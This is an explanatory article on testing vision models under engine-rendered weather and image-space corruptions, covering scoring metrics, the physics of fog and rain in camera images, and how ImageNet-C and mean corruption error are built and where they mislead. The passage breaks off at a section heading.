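# Testing vision models in simulated environments: engine-rendered weather and image-space corruptions

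## How vision models are tested under changed conditions

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a judgement about its contents, for example that it shows a dog, that a cyclist is at the left edge, or that certain pixels are road. Developers train the model on a large collection of labelled images and usually test it on other images from the same collection, most of which show clear, daylit scenes. Cars, drones and security cameras also have to work in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A good score on the original collection is a poor guide to how well a model will do in those conditions, so researchers test them separately.

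Researchers create the changed conditions in two main ways. They either alter existing photographs or build a three-dimensional scene on a computer, set its weather, and render an image of it.

### Outputs and scores

An image classifier scores every class on a fixed list and assigns the whole image the class with the highest score. The usual measure of its performance is the top-1 error rate, the share of images it labels incorrectly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) uses this measure to score classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of altered photographs.

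An object detector outputs a list of rectangular boxes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes each box as having coordinates, a probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each class. Multiplying the object probability by the class probability gives the detector's confidence. To judge whether a box is right, the tester compares it with the correct answer, called the ground truth, which is usually a box drawn by a person. Intersection over union (IoU) measures their agreement as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box with the right class and an IoU above some threshold, often 0.5, is a true positive. Any other box is a false positive, and an object that no box matches is a false negative.

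Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. If a street has four cars and the detector returns five boxes, three of which match a car, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. Accepting less confident boxes tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes.

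A semantic segmentation model outputs a class for every pixel. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, presented a widely used collection of street photographs, mostly from German cities, and scored each class by IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), where the letters stand for the numbers of true positive, false positive and false negative pixels. The mean over all classes is the mIoU. Take an image of sixteen pixels, of which ten are road, four are car and two are pedestrian. Suppose that the model labels all the road correctly but mistakes one car pixel and one pedestrian pixel for road:

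| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Car | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The mIoU is 0.69, although the model labelled 14 of 16 pixels (88%) correctly. If fog makes the model label the last pedestrian pixel as road too, the share of correct pixels falls to 81%, while the mIoU falls to 0.51, because small classes count as much as large ones. Within a class, large objects count more than small ones, as Cordts and colleagues note, because they add up the pixels over the whole test set before dividing. Missing one distant pedestrian in fog therefore barely changes the mIoU.

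In *Metrics Reloaded*, a guide to scoring in medical imaging, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) describe such scores as proxies for what matters in use, and warn that a badly chosen one can misrepresent how a system will do in practice. In runway detection, for example, a box can have a high IoU and still cut off a corner of the runway. The next stage of the landing system needs the corners to work out the aircraft's position, so Zouzou and colleagues also require the box to enclose the whole runway.

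Newer general-purpose models have the same weakness under changed conditions. A vision foundation model outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image and that other programs use. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six such models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as compression and brightness changes. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used the embeddings. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that give text answers to questions about images, reports that having more parameters does not by itself make a model robust.

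### Distribution shift and the shortage of bad-weather photographs

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten real-world cases, including tumour detection in a new hospital and animal recognition with new cameras. They found substantially lower performance after the shift in every case. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as p_train ≠ p_test and distinguishes three forms. In covariate shift the images change, in label shift the classes become more or less common, and in concept shift the correct label for a given image changes. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) treat altered photographs as covariate shift, because adding fog to a photograph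 of a cyclist doesn't change the correct label. Real fog probably also causes some label shift, because fewer people cycle in it.

Accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) photographed Swiss roads in fog, rain and snow and at night. HRNet, a segmentation network trained on the clear days of Cityscapes, scored 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes and 35.3% on the Swiss photographs. Weather and darkness do not explain the whole 45-point drop, because the roads and the camera were different too. The Swiss photographs still contained usable information, since the same network reached 75.0% after training on labelled photographs from that collection.

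Few collections of this kind exist, mainly because researchers can't control when bad weather occurs. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical North American driving. They drove 10,000 km through northern Europe and recorded 1.4 million frames, but obtained only about 1,000 labelled frames of dense fog. Collections assembled for other purposes contain even less bad weather. Sakaridis and colleagues found 1,346 images showing fog, night, rain or snow among the 10,000 segmentation images of BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and only 23 of them showed fog. Cityscapes has no heavy rain or snow because its makers deliberately avoided driving in such weather.

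Labelling the images also takes a long time. Each finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half, and even in clear weather, two annotators who labelled the same 30 images agreed on only 96% of the pixels. The Swiss photographs took 3.3 hours each, or roughly 13,000 hours for all 4,006. Even people can't make out parts of them, so the annotators drafted labels from the bad-weather image, then corrected them using the surrounding video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place.

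To measure what fog alone does to a score, a tester needs two pictures that are alike in everything else, and these are hard to get. For those clear-weather photographs, Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route a second time and matched the frames by satellite position, but other cars were on the road by then and the viewpoint was only approximately the same. Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *WeatherProof*, reject such pairs as too different. They selected closely aligned pairs from existing collections, 174,000 images in all, and report only minute differences apart from the weather. These pairs have other limits, though. Their ten classes include trees, buildings and road but no vehicles or people, rain is often mixed with fog, and nobody chose how strong either would be.

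### Two ways to put fog in a street

An example scene is a street at noon under a clear sky, with a parked car ten metres from the camera, a cyclist at forty metres and houses at the far end.

The easier method is to apply an image-space corruption, which is a change computed on a finished image. To simulate fog, a program blends the colour of every pixel in a clear street photograph towards pale grey. Added noise and blur are other examples. A severity setting controls the strength of the effect, so one photograph can produce a series from haze to thick fog. Each copy matches the clear original except for the corruption, so the same labels apply.

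An ordinary photograph does not record distance, so a simple program that adds fog to it will cover a nearby parked car and a distant cyclist equally. With a depth map, an image that stores each pixel's distance from the camera, the program can add thicker fog over the cyclist. Even then, if the photograph was taken in noon sun, the road keeps the sharp shadows that real fog would soften.

The other remedy adds the fog to the scene before the image is made. A designer builds each object as a mesh, a surface made of small flat polygons, and covers it with a texture, an image that supplies colour and fine detail such as brick or rust. Light sources, each with a direction or position, a colour and a brightness, represent the sun, street lamps and headlights. A renderer is software that uses all this to compute the colour of every pixel a virtual camera would record. A game engine combines a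 renderer with simulated physics and moving characters, so the cyclist can keep riding and the camera can follow. The drone simulator AirSim and the driving simulator CARLA both run on a game engine, while 3DB, a tool for finding weaknesses in vision models, uses a renderer without one.

In a simulated scene, fog is a setting, like the height of the sun. It is called engine-rendered weather because the renderer draws it together with the objects and lights. The tester can render the same street with and without fog, and the software can generate the labels and depth map automatically because it already stores the class and position of every mesh. However, everything in the picture is an approximation, including the bricks and the cyclist, so a model may fail on the rendered street for reasons unrelated to weather.

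By the definitions above, *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applies an image-space corruption to rendered streets. The researchers recorded 666 scenes in the CARLA simulator, because real "weather cannot be commanded", and released each scene clear and at three fog densities, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. CARLA rendered only the clear images and the depth maps, and a separate program then computed the camera fog from them.

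### Four questions a test might answer

People run these tests to learn quite different things, and a result that settles one of them may be useless for another.

If a detector misses the cyclist in one rendered image of a street, that image is enough to show that the failure can occur. It does not show whether a physical street could ever produce the same input. Passing the test proves less, because the tester tried only some of the possible scenes.

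Determining which condition lowers a model's score most requires conditions of similar strength. The Cityscapes-trained HRNet scored 44.8% in the Swiss rain, 38.4% in fog, 35.1% in snow and 20.6% at night, but there is no common scale for comparing the severity of those conditions. Artificial corruptions have numbered severities, but these mostly do not solve the problem. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out that level 3 of one corruption may distort an image far more than level 3 of another, even within one test suite. They propose measuring the distortion at each level, for example by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are. This puts the distortions on a common scale, though they caution that it does not measure how hard an image is for a model.

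Which model is better? Here only the order matters, and the scores themselves may be off. Orders are fragile too. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which models that withstood image corruptions did not withstand a change of dataset. Sakaridis and colleagues tested four networks on their bad-weather photographs, once after training on Cityscapes and once after training on their own images, with these mIoU scores:

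| Network | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on bad-weather images |
|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 43.7% | 65.3% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 41.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepLabv2 | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| HRNet | 35.3% | 75.0% |

HRNet moves from last place to first.

Predicting how often a model will fail requires the most information, because the answer depends on how common each condition is as well as on the model. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's frequency times the failure rate within it. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames in thick fog and in 0.1% of frames in clear weather. If thick fog makes up 0.01% of driving and the rest is in clear weather, fog contributes one miss per 50,000 frames driven, and clear weather contributes about fifty times as many. A test suite's average score doesn't measure this overall rate, because the suite's designers chose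 how much fog to include.

### Comparing simulated with real scores

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the physical conditions being simulated. Predictivity is how well simulated scores forecast real ones, and researchers usually express it as a correlation across several models or conditions.

Pearson correlation measures how closely paired numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the pairs lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means there is no linear trend. Rank correlation is the same calculation with each score replaced by its rank. It equals 1 whenever the models are in the same order in both lists, even if the gaps between their scores differ. For the two columns of network scores above, the Pearson correlation is −0.18 and the rank correlation is −0.4, but with only four networks,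 either figure could easily be due to chance.

A high correlation between scores in simulation and on the road is good evidence of which model is better, but weak evidence of how often any of them will fail. Suppose three models recognise 90%, 80% and 70% of objects in simulation, and 60%, 50% and 40% on the road. The linear and rank correlations are both 1, but the best model misses 40% of objects on the road, four times the 10% it missed in simulation.

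## What weather does to a camera image

Light from the sun or a lamp strikes a surface, which reflects part of it. The reflected light crosses the air, passes through the lens and lands on the sensor, and the camera's software turns the sensor's readings into a picture. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SynFog*, write this chain as

I = f_ISP(f_sensor(f_optics(L)) + n)

where L is the light that arrives from the scene, f_optics is the effect of the lens, f_sensor is the conversion of light into an electrical signal, n is noise, and f_ISP is the camera's built-in image processing. Fog, rain and snow act on L or on the lens. An image-space corruption starts from I, after the camera has finished, so it has to imitate at the end of the chain something that happens near the beginning. For some weather effects this is easy, and for others the photograph doesn't contain enough information.

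### Light and surfaces

Fog and thick cloud spread sunlight across the whole sky, so the sharp shadows in a sunny photograph look out of place once a program adds fog. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) encountered this problem in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* when they added computed fog to Cityscapes to make Foggy Cityscapes. For their high-quality set, they kept only photographs that had an overcast sky and for which their program had correctly taken the fog's colour from a patch of sky. Of 3,475 finely labelled photographs, 550 met both conditions. The alternative is to remove the shadows, which requires estimating how bright each shaded surface would have been under an overcast sky. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) presents Clear2Fog, a program that adds fog to clear driving photographs, and leaves shadow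 removal to future work.

Rain also darkens asphalt and makes it shiny, so the road reflects headlights and shopfronts. Many of the reflected surfaces aren't visible in the photograph, such as a lamp above the frame or the underside of a car. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) describes a workaround in which a neural network first makes the photograph look generally wet, and a physical simulation then adds the falling rain. The network can learn what wet streets usually look like, but it can't reliably reproduce the reflections on a particular road.

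Settled snow is harder still because it buries kerbs and lane markings, rounds off shapes and reflects light upwards onto nearby objects. It can also make the original labels wrong, because pixels that an annotator marked as road may now show a snowbank.

### The fog equation

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that deflect some of a distant object's light away from the camera and deflect other light, mostly from the sky, towards it. This added light, called airlight, makes distant objects in fog look pale instead of dark.

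Let L(x) be the brightness of a ray after it has travelled x metres through fog. Over the next short stretch dx, the droplets remove a fraction β dx of the ray and add the same fraction of airlight, whose brightness is A:

dL/dx = −βL + βA = −β(L − A)

The gap between the ray and the airlight therefore shrinks by the same proportion in every metre. If R is the object's brightness in clear air and d its distance, the gap at the camera is (R − A) exp(−βd). Adding A back gives the standard fog model:

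I = R t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here t is the transmission, the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog. The equation goes back to work by Koschmieder in 1924 and is often named after him.

Take a cyclist's dark coat with R = 0.2, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, in fog with A = 0.9 and β = 0.03 per metre. Behind the cyclist is a paler wall with R = 0.5, so in clear air the two differ by 0.30. The last two columns show a depth-blind program that blends every pixel with t = 0.5:

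| Distance | t | Coat | Coat–wall difference | Coat, depth-blind | Difference, depth-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.015 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Blending fog into an image without accounting for distance makes nearby objects too faint and distant ones much too clear. At 100 metres, the coat stands out from the wall ten times as strongly as it should. A detector that does well on such images may still miss distant cyclists in real fog. ImageNet-C adds fog this way, while *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) uses the fog equation with a depth map.

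### Choosing visibility, depth and airlight

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05. Solving exp(−βd) = 0.05 gives a visibility of about 3/β, so the fog in the example has a visibility of 100 metres. Fog by definition reduces visibility to less than a kilometre, which requires a β of at least 0.003. Foggy Cityscapes comes in five densities, with visibilities from 600 down to 50 metres.

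In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) calculate attenuation from the droplets. They draw droplet radii from a statistical distribution, compute how much light each size blocks, and multiply by the number of droplets.

Expressing severity as visibility gives it a physical unit, which most image corruptions lack, but the stated values still need checking. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives β = 0.0375 for a visibility of 100 metres, but its own formula gives 0.030. The printed value corresponds to 80 metres.

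Adding fog to an image also requires the distance to each point in the scene. Mots'oehli and colleagues had only dashcam footage, so they assumed that distance rises steadily from zero at the bottom of the image to 160 metres at the top. This is reasonable for a flat road, but it puts thicker fog over the roof of a nearby lorry than over its wheels. Laser scanners measure distance directly, but they get no return from the sky. When Mohamed and Huang used a program to fill in the missing distances, it placed patches of sky 40 to 50 metres away, so the added fog would leave those patches too clear.

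Clear2Fog instead estimates depth from the photograph, using the neural network Depth Pro. Within 120 metres, Depth Pro's typical error was 3.9 metres, about twice that of the laser-based method, but it placed the sky more than two kilometres away. Beyond one kilometre the exact depth hardly matters, because t is already close to zero.

Most programs also estimate the airlight from the photograph, by looking for the pixels that seem haziest. The program may pick a pale building by mistake, or it may pick blue sky and tint the fog blue, a fault that *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) describes. Real fog is almost colourless, because its droplets are large enough to scatter all visible colours about equally.

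Mohamed and Huang address both problems. Clear2Fog selects a pixel more than 1,000 metres away and computes its brightness. If the brightness is outside the range 0.637 to 0.856, Clear2Fog moves it into that range. It then uses the same value for red, green and blue. The limits are averages from two collections of real fog photographs, with more than 2,000 images in all. The choice within that range matters because, at 50 metres in the example fog, the coat would have a brightness of 0.54 with the lower limit and 0.71 with the upper one.

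Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images with the same visibility, one from Clear2Fog and one from an older dataset, and the participants judged the Clear2Fog image more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. Detectors did not benefit in the same way. Those trained first on the best version of Clear2Fog and then on real fog scored 0.272 mAP on real foggy photographs, while those trained first on the older method's fog scored 0.279, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The researchers gave both methods the same depth estimates in the detector comparison, so it tested only the airlight, while the human viewers also saw the improvement in depth.

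In another experiment, detectors trained only on Clear2Fog images scored 0.059 and 0.063 mAP on real fog, slightly below the 0.065 of a detector trained on the clear originals. All three scores are very low, and the real photographs came from a different region and camera, so the experiment is weak evidence of how realistic the fog is. It does show that convincing fog alone was not enough to prepare a detector for these photographs.

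### Patchy fog, blur and headlights

The fog equation assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere, that the airlight is equally bright everywhere, and that light deflected out of the line of sight by a droplet never returns to it (single scattering). These are often good approximations on a foggy day in open country.

In *Generation of Synthetic Non-Homogeneous Fog by Discretized Radiative Transfer Equation* (2025), Beregi-Kovacs, Harangi and colleagues dropped the first and third assumptions. Their program divides the path to each object into steps, lets the fog's density vary, and at each step adds light scattered from other directions. They tuned it on 123 pairs of webcam images, each pair showing the same place in cloudy and in foggy weather. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, its output was 10% closer to the real fog than the fog equation's output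 was, a modest gain for a method with many more adjustable values.

Another approach, Monte Carlo path tracing, follows individual rays at random. *SWEET* (Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin, 2023) traces rays backwards from the camera. Each ray travels a random distance before it meets a droplet, and the chance that it gets past distance d is exp(−βd), the same expression as the transmission. The ray changes direction at a droplet, may bounce off an object, and stops at a lamp. Averaging over millions of rays gives the brightness of the image. This method includes light that scatters several times, which the fog equation leaves out.

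Ben-Daoued and colleagues used path tracing to render two simple road scenes in fog and compared them with the fog equation at a visibility of 20 metres. By day, the equation left two pedestrians partly visible in the town scene who had disappeared in the path-traced image. On the open road, the equation instead hid a car and a viaduct that were still visible with path tracing. Path tracing also softened the edges of objects, while the equation kept them sharp. Edges were also soft in a photograph of a French motorway in fog. This confirms that fog blurs edges, but not that the simulated amount of blur is right, because the photograph showed a different place in much thinner fog. Most real-time driving simulators use the same equation, according to Ben-Daoued and colleagues, so engine-rendered fog can have these faults too.

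The equation fails badly for bright lights at night. Suppose a headlight 50 metres away is twenty times brighter than the camera needs to record pure white. In the example fog, 22% of its light reaches the camera directly. That is still more than four times the white level, so the headlight stays white, and scattered light forms a halo around it. A finished photograph, however, stores the headlight as 1, because the camera cuts off everything above white. With a dark night sky, say A = 0.02, the equation turns that 1 into 0.24, a dull grey spot without a halo. In the night scenes of Ben-Daoued and colleagues, path tracing mostly preserved the brightness of a street lamp and surrounded it with a glow, while the equation almost erased the lamp.

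Several methods fix part of this. *Transmittance-Guided Structure-Texture Decomposition for Nighttime Image Dehazing* (2026) replaces the constant A with a value A(x) that varies by pixel, so the air near a lamp can be brighter. *Enhancing Visibility in Nighttime Haze Images* (2023) locates the lamps in a photograph and spreads their light into a glow, shaped by how fog droplets scatter light mostly forward. Both methods use only the image, so they miss the light that a headlight just outside the frame would add to the fog.

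Xie and colleagues tested path tracing against physical fog. They filled a glass box 1.5 metres long with mist, lit it with lamps in the dark, measured the fog's density with a laser, and photographed a colour chart inside. They rebuilt the box in software. As the fog thickened, the chart's colours changed in the simulation as they did in the photographs, while the fog equation gave a different trend. The test supports the physics of the method, though a small box is much simpler than a street.

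They also checked whether the extra realism helps in training. They trained one network to remove fog from path-traced images that included a camera simulation, and another on the same scenes with fog from the equation. Each network then removed fog from real photographs before a detector was run on them. On photographs from Zurich, the detector reached 69.7% mAP with the first network and 59.7% with the second. On a second collection of real foggy photographs, it reached 55.3% with either network.

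### Rain in the air and drops on the lens

Fog changes slowly, and its effect depends mainly on distance. In rain, distant drops merge into a veil like thin fog, while drops near the camera appear as separate streaks. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) simulates both effects, at rainfall rates up to 200 millimetres per hour. A streak takes its colour from the light that the drop bends towards the camera, so it looks different against a dark wall than against the sky.

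How rain looks also depends on the camera's exposure time. A large raindrop falls at about nine metres per second, so it leaves a streak nine centimetres long during an exposure of 1/100 of a second and less than one centimetre long during 1/1,000 of a second. The same rain can look heavy in one camera's images and almost invisible in another's. A program that draws identical white lines over every photograph does not reproduce these differences.

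A drop on the lens or windscreen is too close to be in focus. It acts as a small extra lens, squeezing a wide view of the surroundings into a blurred patch. Blurring a round area of the photograph imitates this roughly, but the light in a real drop comes from a much wider area than the part of the street behind it, sometimes from outside the frame. Simulated lens flare can also ignore where the light comes from. Mots'oehli and colleagues add a soft bright spot at a random place in the upper part of the image, whether or not the sun is there.

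### Before or after the camera's processing

The sensor's raw readings are proportional to the amount of light. Each sensor pixel usually records only one colour, so the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also reduces noise, corrects the colours, and applies a tone curve, which brightens dark areas so the picture looks natural on a screen. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes these steps in roughly this order. Most cameras then compress the file by discarding fine detail.

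The fog equation describes light, but most programs apply it to the finished picture, after the tone curve. A common approximation of that curve raises each brightness to the power 1/2.2. For the coat at 10 metres, adding fog before the curve gives 0.65. Adding it after the curve gives 0.60, which makes the fog too thin. The correct order would give 0.60 for β = 0.020, or a visibility of about 150 metres. At 50 metres the same mistake corresponds to β = 0.025, so the size of the error changes with distance.

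Noise has a larger effect. Light arrives as separate photons, and a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Suppose a white pixel collects 10,000 photons. In clear air, the coat gives 2,000 photons with a variation of 45, and the wall behind it gives 3,000 more, a difference 67 times the noise. In the example fog at 100 metres, that difference shrinks to about 150 photons. The airlight also raises the total to about 8,700 photons and the variation to 93, so the difference is only 1.6 times the noise.

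If a program adds the same fog to the clear photograph, it shrinks the noise along with the difference, and the ratio stays at 67. Ignoring rounding, the cyclist is only faint, and a network could recover the outline by increasing the contrast. In real fog, increasing the contrast amplifies the noise too. Xie and colleagues observed this in a real foggy photograph, where the noise became more visible in areas of denser fog.

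This may help explain a surprising result from Venkatachalam and colleagues, who added fog to finished photographs and tested a pedestrian detector trained only on ordinary images. Its average precision fell only from 0.43 in clear air to 0.37 at a visibility of 30 metres. Many of the pedestrians may also have been close to the camera, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of noise in training images by making a second version of their dataset without noise. With noise in the training images, detection after fog removal was 2.0 points better on the Zurich photographs and 0.8 points better on the second collection. Chance differences between training runs could account for part of these small gains.

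Compression creates a similar difference between fog in the scene and fog added to the image afterwards. A camera in fog compresses the foggy picture and may discard what little is visible of a distant cyclist, whereas a program that adds fog later starts from a file in which the cyclist was easy to see.

A more careful program can first undo part of the camera's processing. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) deals with lens blur. It converts raw images to values proportional to light, handles overexposed areas in that form, converts the images back to raw form, adds noise and then runs the camera's full processing. The same order of steps would suit fog, but it works best with raw files, and most photo collections contain only the finished pictures.

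### Pixels, depth or the whole scene

Kar and colleagues sort their image changes by the information each one needs. Sensor noise and coarser colours need only the photograph. Fog and focus blur also need depth, and new lights and shadows need a 3D model of the scene. Weather effects can be sorted in the same way:

| Effect | Where it arises | Information needed for a faithful version |
|---|---|---|
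| Sensor noise, compression | Sensor and processing | Pixels, preferably raw |
| Uniform daytime fog | Air | Pixels, depth, airlight |
| Patchy fog | Air | The same, plus the fog's density at each point |
| Rain streaks | Air | Depth, surrounding light, exposure time |
| Glow around lamps | Air | Depth and all nearby lamps, including those out of view |
| Drops on the lens | Lens | Drop shapes and a wide view of the scene |
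| Lost shadows, wet roads, settled snow | Surfaces | The whole scene: shapes, materials and lights |

Every effect in the table also has a simple imitation that uses only the image's pixels. Testing with the imitation can still show, for example, whether a model tolerates low contrast, but the score doesn't measure how the model handles the weather itself.

In video, each frame also has to be consistent with the one before. As a cyclist rides from 50 metres to 10 metres away, the coat should darken smoothly from 0.74 to 0.38. If a program estimates depth separately for each frame and its estimate for a cyclist at 50 metres jumps between 40 and 60 metres, the coat flickers between 0.69 and 0.78. Patches of fog have to drift through the street, while a drop on the lens has to stay in the same part of the picture as the street moves behind it. A simulator can store the positions of the fog and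 the drops and carry them from one frame to the next. A program that edits single photographs has to reconstruct that information, and any errors can appear as flicker that real weather would not cause.

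## Test suites made by altering photographs

To turn photographs into a robustness test, a researcher chooses some alterations, sets a few strengths for each, and runs a program that applies them to every image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known suite, ImageNet-C. It alters photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes such as toucan and pelican. Later suites have added depth, video and generative models, but most still follow the same procedure.

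### Building ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, at five severities each. This gives 75 altered copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million images.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

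The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which programmers also use to generate artificial landscapes. The algorithm starts with a value at each corner of a square. It sets the centre to the average of the corners plus a random amount, then sets the middle of each side from its neighbours in the same way. It repeats both steps on the four smaller squares, with smaller random amounts, until every pixel has a value. YAMLE, a machine learning library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, calls the result a height map. In the fog, the map's high points become pale patches and its low points dark ones. Each photograph gets its own random pattern.

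Let x be the brightness of a pixel in the original photograph and p the value of the pattern at that pixel, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the brightest pixel in the photograph is 1, the program computes

(x + c p) / (1 + c)

where the constant c depends on the severity. Writing t for 1/(1 + c) turns this into x t + p(1 − t), which has the same form as the fog equation. However, t is now the same at every distance, and a random pattern has replaced the airlight. In the original code, c rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5, so t falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

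At severity 1, the brightness of a cyclist's dark coat changes from 0.2 to 0.62 under a pale patch (p = 0.9) and to 0.14 under a dark one (p = 0.1). Real daytime fog would brighten the coat in both cases.

To make snow, the program draws a random brightness for each pixel and sets values below a threshold to zero, which leaves scattered specks. It then smears the specks into streaks at a random angle within 45 degrees of vertical, as a copy of the code on Hugging Face shows. The original code also whitens the photograph and adds the streaks twice, the second time upside down. The program doesn't give the flakes a distance from the camera, so they can't pass behind a car, and none settle on the ground. For frost, the program adds to the photograph a random crop from one of a few pictures of ice crystals, as if the lens or a window had iced over.

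Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions. They cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur performed poorly on other types. A network trained on the test corruptions may therefore score well without being robust in general. They also supply four extra corruptions, one for each group, for further experiments.

### Mean corruption error

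Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a corruption c, they add up the model's top-1 error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E stands for the model's error rates and A for AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

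Suppose that AlexNet and a newer model have these error rates in fog:

| Model | Clear | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 64% | 72% | 80% | 88% | 96% | 400 |
| Newer model | 24% | 44% | 52% | 60% | 68% | 76% | 300 |

At each severity, fog lowers both models' accuracy by the same amount, from 20 points at the first to 52 at the last. The newer model's corruption error is 300/400, or 75%, only because it was 20 points more accurate without fog, so the figure doesn't show a gain in robustness.

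The relative corruption error corrects for this by first subtracting each model's error on clear images. In the example, it is (300 − 5 × 24) / (400 − 5 × 44) = 180/180, or 100%, so the newer model is no more robust than AlexNet by this measure.

ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on the original photographs, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%. By the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness changed little from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and even declined slightly.

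The average can also improve more than performance in fog does. Hendrycks (2021) reports in *The Many Faces* that pretraining ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 65.8%. Its corruption error for Gaussian noise fell from 80% to 61%, but for fog it fell only from 66% to 61%.

A companion suite, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model's answers stay stable. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score is based on how often the predicted class changes between frames, again relative to AlexNet. A model that gives every frame the same wrong answer gets a perfect score, so testers need the error rate as well.

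### Detection, segmentation and borrowed labels

Most corruptions leave the original boxes and pixel labels valid, so the method was easy to extend to detection and segmentation. The free Python package *imagecorruptions*, available on PyPI, applies the 15 corruptions to any folder of images. Testers usually score a detector by averaging its mAP over all corruptions and severities, and often divide the result by its mAP on the clean images.

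Corruptions designed for image classification can cause problems when applied to street scenes. Elastic distortion moves pixels slightly, which hardly matters if the whole image has one label, such as "pelican", but can shift a pedestrian's outline away from the labelled one. The same severity setting can also be a much easier test on larger street-scene photographs. A blur eight pixels wide covers 1/28 of the width of a 224-pixel photograph, the size that many ImageNet classifiers use, but only 1/256 of the width of a Cityscapes photograph.

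Reusing labels can save hours of work per photograph, and the exact clean originals make small effects easier to measure. Suppose that a classifier gets 240 of 1,000 clean images wrong and 300 of their foggy copies, a difference of 6 percentage points. If the two sets showed unrelated scenes, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.24 × 0.76/1000 + 0.30 × 0.70/1000) = 0.020, or 2.0 points.

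With exact pairs, only the images on which the result changes matter. If fog turns 70 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, the standard error is

√((0.08 − 0.06²)/1000) = 0.009, or 0.9 points.

To reach the same precision with unrelated scenes, the tester would need about five times as many images.

Labels copied from the clear photograph can mark objects that are no longer visible in the altered one. If dense fog completely hides a distant cyclist, the test still penalizes the detector for missing the cyclist. The altered photographs also still show how people behave in fine weather, with headlights off, no umbrellas, and traffic at its usual distances.

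### Adding depth and shape

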